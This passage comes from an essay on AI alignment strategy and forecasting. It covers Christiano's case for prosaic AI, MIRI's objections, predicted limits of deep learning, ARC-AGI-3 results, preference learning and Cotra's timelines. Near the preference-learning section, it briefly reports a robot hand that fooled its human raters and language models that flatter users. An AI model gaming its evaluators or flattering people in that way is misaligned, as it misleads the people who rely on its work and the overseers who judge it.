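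MIRI itself expected more progress on the older programme than on the machine learning agenda. For 2016, MIRI (2016) forecast sizable progress on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to statements whose truth follows from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. It forecast only modest progress on the main machine learning topics. In 2015 it had made less progress than it expected on one of them, making systems tolerant of their designers' errors. The forecast for logical uncertainty seems to have been right, since by October 2016 MIRI had released *Logical Induction*, which gives a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them.

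### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had supplied some of the initial ideas for MIRI's second agenda, went further in November 2016, arguing that the kind of AI then being built should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He coined the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. This is narrower than AGI based on deep learning, because a neural network that depended on a fundamental new insight wouldn't count as prosaic.

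He thought a superhuman system of this kind would most likely come from reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as profit. An automated company trained to maximise profit might benefit its shareholders as long as they controlled its hardware and the law could restrain it. If it became much more powerful than its owners and the police, nobody would have a ready way to make it serve their interests. Developers could agree to handicap their systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

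He also rejected waiting to see what AGI looks like. If AGI requires no new ideas about intelligence, its arrival won't supply a missing idea about alignment either. Having the system to experiment on might make researchers several times more efficient, but they would still lack a method they could turn into code.

From there the argument goes through the chance of prosaic AGI, what happens if AGI turns out not to be prosaic, and timing.

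Christiano put the chance that people will build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with lots of computing power and data had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He guessed that even in 1990, someone forced to write down a concrete way to build AGI could easily have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

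If AGI does need new ideas, he thought the work would very likely still help, because whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI, and the builders will have to deal with the alignment problems those techniques cause. This step matters a great deal because a 10% chance of prosaic AGI leaves up to a 90% chance of something else.

He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. He also thought AGI much more likely to be prosaic in the early case, presumably because there would be less time for new ideas. He based the factor of ten on diminishing returns but gave no calculation. It could arise if each doubling of the total hours spent on alignment is worth the same amount, which makes the value of an extra hour inversely proportional to the total. If researchers would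 put in 1 million hours before an early AGI and 10 million before a late one, an extra hour is worth ten times as much in the early case. With 3 million hours in the late case, the factor would be three, so the estimate depends on how fast the field would grow.

### The cost of not knowing the details

Someone might accept all this and still object that nobody in 2016 knew which network design or training method AGI would use. Christiano replied that most ideas for alignment depended only weakly on such details. He also gave a limit on how much they could matter, even if every possibility required a completely different solution:

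largest possible speed-up from knowing in advance = 1 / probability of the likeliest possibility

A team with 1,000 hours to spend might face three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it knows which design will win, all 1,000 hours are useful. If it doesn't, it can put all its time into the most likely one, which gives it a 50% chance of 1,000 useful hours and a 50% chance of none, or 500 on average. Knowing in advance therefore doubles the average, a factor of 1/0.5. Overlap between the solutions makes the factor smaller. If 40% of the work on the first design would carry over to either of the others, the average without advance knowledge rises to 700 hours and the factor falls to about 1.4.

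The calculation assumes that the list of designs is complete and that each would be about equally hard to align. It is also meant for uncertainty about the details of prosaic AI. If we apply it to whether AGI will be prosaic, a probability of 10% means that waiting could make the work up to ten times as effective, which is a good reason to wait for more information. At that probability, Christiano's case depends on shared problems and timing.

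### MIRI's objection

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed that the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply than anyone did at the time, and that people would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without that understanding.

An experiment from 2002 illustrates why MIRI was so worried about systems that nobody understands. By MIRI's account, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One solution had no proper oscillator and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had tested only on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would have had no warning that this could happen. Gradient descent also searches for whatever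 works, and MIRI expected far more capable systems to find solutions that are far harder to anticipate.

The first of Christiano's two replies was that nobody could reasonably be confident that prosaic AGI was impossible to align. Showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible way of solving it, just as showing that a computer system is secure means ruling out every possible attack. He thought no argument against aligning prosaic AGI came close to that rigour.

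This is a good reply to a claim that alignment is impossible, but a weaker one to MIRI's practical worry, because alignment could be possible in principle and still take longer than the time available. The lack of a proof that alignment is impossible is also little reason to expect that anyone will achieve it.

His other reply was that if the problem is infeasible, people urgently need to know. They could not expect to catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, so they would have to agree not to build it or find some other way to coordinate. Strong evidence of infeasibility might persuade AI researchers to coordinate, and the natural way to get that evidence is to try to solve the problem. I think this is the better of the two replies, but it assumes that failure would be informative. Ten years of failed attempts might convince MIRI that the problem is infeasible while everyone else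 still hopes that the next idea will work.

### Where the disagreement stood in 2019

By August 2019 the two sides had debated for years without settling much. AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, interviewed Paul Christiano for *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance, so thoroughly that no further engineering would be needed. He thought MIRI would put the chance close to zero.

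Much of that gap came from disagreement about how much to infer from failed attempts. In Christiano's experience, most clearly stated problems about algorithms either turn out to be impossible or can be solved with a reasonable amount of work, often within ten years, so he learned little from a few failures. MIRI's researchers thought they had already identified a core difficulty and that his proposals moved it elsewhere without solving it. He replied that hardly any serious candidate solutions had been tried yet.

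Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about how much a solution needed to achieve. Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, and he thought MIRI would more readily settle for an AI that could do one thing. But he was content to help people align the first generation of advanced systems and leave the next generation to people and AIs who would know more, whereas MIRI wanted a solution that would also cover what those first systems went on to build.

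None of this depends much on whether deep learning will last. Someone certain that AGI would be a neural network could still side with MIRI, conclude that neural networks are too hard to align, and work on theory or on slowing development.

The interviewers also asked what would follow if AGI turned out not to be prosaic. Christiano, more cautious than he had been in 2016, said his solution might then be "totally useless", or it might share problems with the one people needed. He leaned towards the second, because even aligning an expert system seemed to involve much of the same reasoning. He also expected learning to play some part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too.

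### The premises after ten years

The premise about learning algorithms and computing power has held up best, since the same general approach later produced large language models.

Christiano's estimate of more than 10% for prosaic AGI now looks very low, though the question remains open because researchers don't generally accept any existing system as AGI. In 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 95% that the first AGI would be based on deep learning, but that condition is easier to satisfy than Christiano's definition. It is also hard to say what counts as a qualitatively new idea. The transformer, which appeared the year after his post, could be called either a new insight or a better arrangement of familiar parts.

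His guess about training was only partly right. Language models are usually trained with rewards only after they have been trained to predict text, so rewards play a smaller role than in the systems he described. But this supports his claim that the details could wait, because researchers still face the problem of getting a trained system to do what people want instead of whatever earns a high score, even though training methods have changed considerably.

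Nobody has tested the premise that the work would carry over to a different kind of AI, because deep learning has no successor yet. The timing premise is also unresolved, because Christiano's 15-year period ends in November 2031 and MIRI's 20-year period ends in August 2036. No one can observe the factor of ten directly, and a researcher choosing a topic today would need a new estimate anyway, because many more people work on alignment now than in 2016.

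The dispute over feasibility is also unresolved. Christiano gave a complete solution on paper at least a one-in-three chance. Researchers have not produced one, and MIRI, which has since changed its strategy, has not shown that one is impossible.

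## Predicted limits of deep learning, 2017 to 2020

In his case for studying prosaic AI, Christiano assumed that learning algorithms would keep improving with more data and computing power. Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers argued that progress would soon slow, or that neural networks would never acquire certain abilities. Predictions about particular abilities are fairly easy to check, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

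### Marcus's ten concerns

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns about the technique as it stood that January:

1. It needs very large amounts of data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states outright.
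5. Its workings are opaque.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It doesn't distinguish causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. Its answers are good approximations that people often can't fully trust.
10. Engineers find it hard to build dependable systems with it.

Some of these are matters of degree and hard to score, but four came with examples that anyone could test.

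To illustrate deep learning's need for data, Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears this once can immediately tell whether a friend has a schmister. Deep learning in 2018 had no way to learn from a spoken definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

His main example of poor transfer was Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. In a popular video, a DeepMind system seemed to discover that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. But when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle up or down, or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, a newer DeepMind system failed. Small changes also hurt programs that find the answer to a question in a short passage. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage,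 the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls the underlying fault shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical associations that give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

The concern about hierarchy comes from linguistics. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, even though the words next to "set a record" are "the Atlantic". Language networks of the time treated a sentence as just a sequence of words. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found in 2017 that such networks did well when new sentences differed only slightly from the training examples, but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts systematically.

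Neural networks were easy to fool. They had classified a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus, and a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.

Marcus thought many of these failures had a single cause, which he had demonstrated with much smaller networks in 1997. He trained them to return the same binary number they were given, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned the examples and handled some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on all the odd numbers, returning 14 when given 15, for instance. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so no example had required a network to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in the gaps between their examples but can't go beyond them, and that adding more layers doesn't help.

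He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, using neural networks for perception and symbol-manipulating programs for abstract reasoning. He therefore denied that existing methods would scale to AGI. He did not expect deep learning to disappear, but he left open whether it would stay dominant.

Marcus also considered a proposal by Yann LeCun and others to train networks without labelled examples, by having them predict the next frame of a video. He thought this useful but did not see it as progress towards open-ended inference. Large language models are trained in much the same way, on text instead of video, and they are far better at open-ended inference than anything available in 2018.

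Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, was more radical than Marcus. In 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. Training models to predict text removed most of that dependence, and laboratories kept using backpropagation.

### Twenty-five interviews

Marcus's list gives one critic's view. Carla Zoe Cremer collected arguments from both sides by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. She asked what might stop deep learning from producing high-level machine intelligence, which she defined as a system that matches average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The others were three philosophers, two psychologists, two mathematicians, two neuroscientists and an engineer.

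All of them thought deep learning was useful. Between them they named 40 limitations, from a weak grasp of grammar to a lack of conscious perception. Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support their positions, and found five:

- **Abstraction:** whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively.
- **Generalisation:** whether their success on new test examples is a reason for optimism.
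- **Explanatory models:** whether a system needs a compact model of what causes what, and whether deep learning can build one.
- **Emergence of planning:** whether networks will learn to plan over long periods if their training environments are complex enough.
- **Intervention:** whether a system has to learn by acting on the real world, and whether deep learning allows this.

Optimists expected abilities such as planning to emerge as networks grew. Pessimists rarely believed that data and computing power would be enough, and thought the easy successes might soon run out. When pessimists thought an ability would require a new insight, optimists tended to think that deep learning would acquire the ability anyway or that intelligence didn't require it.

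One optimist argued from uncertainty about which view was right. Under some reasonable models of AI progress, the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years was 50%. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could give those models a combined weight of at most 0.2% (0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001). Given how much experts disagree, that is a lot of confidence that the models are wrong. The argument is weaker against moderate pessimists, because someone who gives the optimistic models a weight of 10% need only accept a 5% chance.

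The study can't show how common any of these views were, because Cremer chose her experts for the variety of their arguments and preferred people who lived nearby or were already familiar with the idea of advanced AI. Some of the 40 limitations overlap, so the number doesn't measure how many obstacles remained. The study is better read as a list of things to test, and it was well timed for that because the interviews ended shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, its first very large language model.

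### The argument from computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers who tried to build human knowledge into AI systems were repeating an old mistake. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so much more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Methods that can use the extra computation eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge.

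Sutton cited four fields in which general methods had replaced methods built on human expertise. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers had abandoned their hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for making discoveries, rather than what people have already discovered.

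These systems still used some human knowledge, though. Sutton acknowledged that vision networks used convolution, a design that applies the same calculation at every position in an image. As Marcus had pointed out, this builds in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves. Sutton's examples also came mostly from games and perception, where success is easy to measure, and it is less obvious that the lesson holds for tasks without a clear score.

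Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends search and learning in general, not deep learning specifically, and learning played only a small part in the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. If someone found a method that used computing power better than gradient descent does, his argument would support the new method. The argument counts more heavily against the hybrid systems that Marcus wanted, at least those that depend on handwritten knowledge.

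Sutton's essay contained no numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied some the following January. They trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (their term for weights), and measured how well each predicted unseen text. The loss fell along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as the model, the dataset or the amount of computation grew. The law for computation is:

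loss = (310,000,000 / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is the computation used for training, in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The formula applies when data is plentiful and the model is the best size for that amount of computation.

With 1 petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66. With 10, it gives 2.37, which is 11% lower. At a loss of 2.66, the model typically assigns a probability of about 7.0% to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. At 2.37, the probability is about 9.4%. Each further tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by another 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation, since 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20.

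The returns from scaling diminished steeply but predictably, and performance showed no sign of levelling off across the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. They advised using most of any extra computation for bigger models, so that with ten times as much computation, the model would grow about fivefold and the data only twofold. DeepMind researchers revised this in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate.

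The results were relevant to two of Marcus's concerns. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss. Models did worse on kinds of text they hadn't trained on, such as books or Wikipedia, but the gap stayed roughly constant as they improved. This is only a mild form of transfer, because Wikipedia is much closer to other web pages than an odd number is to the even numbers in Marcus's experiment.

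The scaling laws also did not settle the dispute among Cremer's experts, because they predict loss, and nobody knew which abilities would come with a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They also calculated that their laws must break down by around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, because beyond that point the predicted loss would be lower than the available data could support.

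### How the predicted limits have fared

In 2019 François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, meant to test abstraction directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models made very little progress on these puzzles until late 2024, but have since nearly solved them. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions of the test measured passive problem-solving, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to adapt as it explores an unfamiliar environment.

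ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the leading models scored below 1%. The scoring heavily penalizes extra actions. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% on that level.

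By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human player would get about the same score, so the result doesn't mean that Astra failed on 37% of the games. Astra took the test in ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes of its own choosing. In a second harness, with memory features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9%.

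Memory had already caused an argument in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% with two settings changed, one to keep the reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of cutting it off. That is a nearly fivefold improvement, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold one, so the two percentages may not come from the same set of games.

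Earlier in the year, the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 attempts by two older models and found that they identified local effects but couldn't combine them into a working model of the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7 in a game about painting. By its sixth move, the model had learned how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but it never inferred that it had to do one before the other to copy the target picture. This looks like the missing explanatory model that Cremer's pessimists described. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the same game once it could keep its reasoning, though no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. At least part of the apparent inability to understand the game therefore came from not retaining earlier reasoning.

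Marcus complained in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. OpenAI now credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s.

| Predicted limit | Evidence from 2026 | What was added to the network | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness (ARC Prize) | Notes and memory management | Largely overcome |
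| Mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture open for decades, by its developer's account (OpenAI) | Long written reasoning before the answer | Largely overcome |
| Planning over long tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed (OpenAI) | In ARC-AGI-3, stored reasoning and summaries | Reduced |
| Learning from few examples | Models learn unfamiliar games in few enough moves to score well on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | Notes and examples in the model's input | Reduced |
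| Learning after deployment | GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.8% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning (The Decoder) | Stored text, while the weights stay fixed | Worked around |
| Reliability | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one (The Decoder) | A harness built by hand, which helped only on the familiar game | Still standing |

The evidence on planning is weaker than the rest. Pokémon takes most people dozens of hours, but the game responds to every move and most mistakes are easy to undo. A business plan or a research project may give no clear feedback for months.

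A current chatbot can use Marcus's example word, "schmister", correctly after reading its definition, so the example no longer shows a limit of deep learning. But learning from few examples has hardly improved in training, which still takes far more text than a person ever sees. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used contained about 16 billion words, and someone who read 20,000 words a day would need about 2,200 years to finish it. The datasets used to train current models are much larger. This comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, because people also learn from sights, sounds and touch, and a child who plays with one toy sees it from hundreds of angles.

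Learning after deployment is the clearest case of a workaround. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so anything it learns later must be stored as text that it rereads each time. This works well within a game, but notes are probably a poor substitute for the skill a person builds up over years in a job.

Reliability also limits planning. If a system gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake is fatal, so a system that notices and corrects its errors will do better. Claude Opus 4.6, shown in the table, is an older model, and newer ones do much better on unfamiliar games. But even Astra's score depends heavily on the software around it, and average game scores are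 a poor measure of rare failures.

Marcus was right that neural networks would need additions, but most were not the ones he had in mind. Nobody gave these models rules of logic or a handwritten theory of physics. The network writes the notes and summaries for its own use, and it learned to write them by gradient descent. If a hybrid is classified by the part that would be hardest to replace, as suggested earlier, all the systems in the table are still deep learning.

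Some additions do contain human knowledge of the task. Responding to OpenAI's July results, Chollet said that a harness made specially for ARC-AGI-3 is off limits, while general settings available to every customer are fair, The Decoder reports. This distinction also matters for judging Marcus's predictions. The 97.1% for Opus 4.6 mostly measured the skill of the people who built its harness. Astra's notes are a general method of the kind Sutton recommended.

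### The paradigmatic gap

Marcus and Cremer were concerned with what deep learning could do. In 2018 a computer scientist who had attended an AI safety workshop organised by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked what would happen to safety research if AI methods changed. Much of this research dealt with systems only somewhat more advanced than existing ones, in the hope that the results would also apply to far more powerful systems. The computer scientist thought a "paradigmatic gap" between the systems being studied and the more powerful ones might make the work irrelevant.

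The argument rests on an analogy with horses. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 of them, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it, since the growing city depended on horses. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Nobody working on manure could have prepared for those.

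A change in AI methods can make earlier safety work obsolete in two ways. The problem may disappear, as horse manure in city streets did when cars replaced horses. The problem may also remain, but the old solutions stop working. Runaway horses injured pedestrians and so do cars, but the measures that prevent deaths today, such as airbags and traffic lights, have little to do with controlling a horse.

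The critic listed features of machine learning that might not last, including gradient-based learning, training by reward, and the separation between training a system and using it. The critic guessed that most of them would be obsolete within decades. Research should therefore aim to succeed whether or not these features survive, and anyone choosing a topic should consider how likely the features are to survive.

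This last recommendation is hard to dispute, but the analogy exaggerates the danger because it relies on one case in which the old work turned out to be useless. Other safety measures survived the same change. The rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road, for example, is older than the car. The critic also found it difficult to estimate the probability of a paradigm change, and without an estimate, readers can't use the objection to decide how much to discount any particular project. Some colleagues who read the argument before publication replied that safety research might carry over. The critic agreed about the most philosophical work but remained unconvinced about the rest.

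### A test case: learning from human preferences

The critic's one example from AI was the problem of specifying rewards for advanced systems, which seemed very important in 2018 but would matter only if several features of machine learning at the time lasted. A method for addressing this problem already existed, and its later history is a partial test of the objection.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. One of these was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two short clips of the robot's movements and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices:

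chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the chance that the person chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%. Gradient descent adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the person's choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also used the method on Atari games.

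OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first for small tasks and summarising texts, and in 2022 for following instructions in general. People now compared written answers instead of video clips. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI used much the same procedure to train ChatGPT.

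The comparisons, the reward model and the training by reward stayed the same in principle when the method moved from simulated robots to language, and from small networks to very large transformers. To make the method work there, the developers began with a model that had already learned to predict text, showed it examples of good answers, and added a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss the 2017 work on the grounds that nobody would build advanced AI out of toy robots.

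This case is, however, a fairly weak test of the paradigmatic gap. Transformers were a new kind of network for the method, but they were still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and nearly everything on the critic's list of doubtful features was still in place. The case shows that a safety method can survive large changes within deep learning. The critic was thinking in decades, and a successor to deep learning would be a much harder test.

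The method's main weakness also carried over to language models. In 2017 a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, because the people judging it could see only the video. Language models trained on people's ratings tend to flatter users and sound more certain than they should for much the same reason. Researchers who studied this weakness in robots were therefore working on a problem that still matters.

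It is also a single case, and a famous success. In the same year, researchers at DeepMind published tiny grid-based games as minimal safety checks for systems trained by reward. Those games have played little part in the development of language models, even though deep learning remained the dominant approach.

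## 2020 to 2023: forecasts and funding built on deep learning

GPT-3 took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The scaling laws suggested that networks would keep improving as they grew larger, so people began to ask how much computation an AI that could transform the world would need, and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to calculate this for her employer, Open Philanthropy, in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She started from deep learning as it stood in 2020, and funders of alignment research soon did the same.

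### The computation in a brain

Cotra's forecast concerns transformative AI, which she defined as a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, lowered that estimate for each later year to account for better algorithms, and compared it with how much computation the best-funded AI project could afford.

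Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She treated the brain as the product of a kind of training and considered six ways to count the computation involved, which she called biological anchors. The research group Epoch AI gives these central estimates and weights in its 2022 summary of the report:

| Hypothesis | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
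| Lifetime: what one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome: a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
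| None: every estimate above is much too low | Higher still | 10% |

The three neural network hypotheses assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change to it helped. For a network that predicts the next word, they can tell at once, but for one that runs a company, they might have to wait months. The short horizon ranges from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days, and the long one up to 32 years.

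The 10% for "none" covers only the possibility that training would take far more computation than any of the hypotheses allow. It does not account for a successor to deep learning that needs less. It also caps the model's probability of transformative AI by any date at 90%.

### One path through the model

For the neural network hypotheses, the calculation is:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

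In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay attacking Cotra's model, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) cites 10^16 operations per second for a network equivalent to a brain, and 10^13 training examples. The geometric midpoint of the medium horizon is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying the three gives about 3 × 10^33 operations. Cotra used wide ranges instead of single values, and Epoch AI puts the centre of her medium-horizon range ten times higher, at 3 × 10^34. That is 300 billion times the computation used for GPT-3, or about 38 doublings.

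Cotra assumed three trends that would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. At that rate, the 38 doublings needed from GPT-3 in 2020 would take 29 years, making the training run affordable in 2049.

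This is a simplification. Cotra expected faster growth up to 2025, which would bring the date forward. She also set limits on how far prices could fall and capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output.

By 2050 this path reaches about 5 × 10^34 operations, well above the central estimates for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses, which together have 30% of the weight. It is close to the centre of the medium-horizon range, so about half of that hypothesis's 30% counts as well. This gives a probability of roughly 45% by 2050, close to the 47% in Cotra's full model. Her model gave 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, and she took 2050 as her median.

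The choice of hypothesis matters less than the rate of growth or the combination of assumptions. The long-horizon estimate is 100,000 times the short-horizon one, but at 1.3 doublings a year this moves the date by only 13 years, from 2043 to 2056. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but that her conservative assumptions gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%.

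In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forward to 2040. Epoch AI lists her revised chances as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had earlier pictured a system able to do almost any remote job. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the short horizon more plausible. Neither reason involved a new view about whether deep learning would last.

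### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. His essay is an imaginary debate with people who had made such forecasts, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew what program would give them human-level intelligence.

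Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power is easy to plot on a graph. He argues that we can't estimate the computing power needed from the brain, because an AI will use computation differently. Likewise, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

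Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms only as a steady fall in the computing power needed to do the same thing. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the past. If algorithms halve that amount every two or three years, someone in 2006 could have matched the AlphaGo of 2016 with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But networks with many layers didn't work in 2006, and more computing power would not have fixed them. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to turn more computation into better results.

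He expected something similar to happen again. If AGI came as late as 2040, its makers would reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take". If it came by 2025, researchers might already know the route, but Cotra's median would then be wrong. He also suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4.

The objection could hold even if deep learning continues. Yudkowsky's example of a change that could make the forecast wrong was mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. He classed it as deep learning and did not particularly expect it to succeed, but many large language models now use it. The objection therefore covers both a form of deep learning that needs much less compute and a successor to deep learning, but only a successor would make research on neural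 networks obsolete.

Yudkowsky was certain that better methods than gradient descent exist, but said he knew much less about when people would find them. He guessed that if gradient descent did produce the first dangerous AI, it would probably do so before about 2040, because researchers would have a more efficient method by then. The contest example supports the first claim, since it shows how quickly an unforeseen method can change how much can be done with a given amount of computation, but it does little to help predict when the next such method will appear.

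### Karnofsky's reply: a latest date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed that people almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way the model describes. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, without any single enormous training run. But he thought the model was still useful for setting a rough latest date for transformative AI's arrival.

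If present methods would produce transformative AI by 2050 as long as developers kept buying more computation, a new method would replace them only if it were cheaper or quicker, and transformative AI would then arrive before 2050. Developers could ignore a more expensive method. So 2050 is a kind of upper limit, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which method developers will use.

Karnofsky used the model this way to set his own odds at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He kept the later figures well below certainty because a lack of computation might not be the only obstacle. Some tasks may offer too little data or be impossible to practise millions of times.

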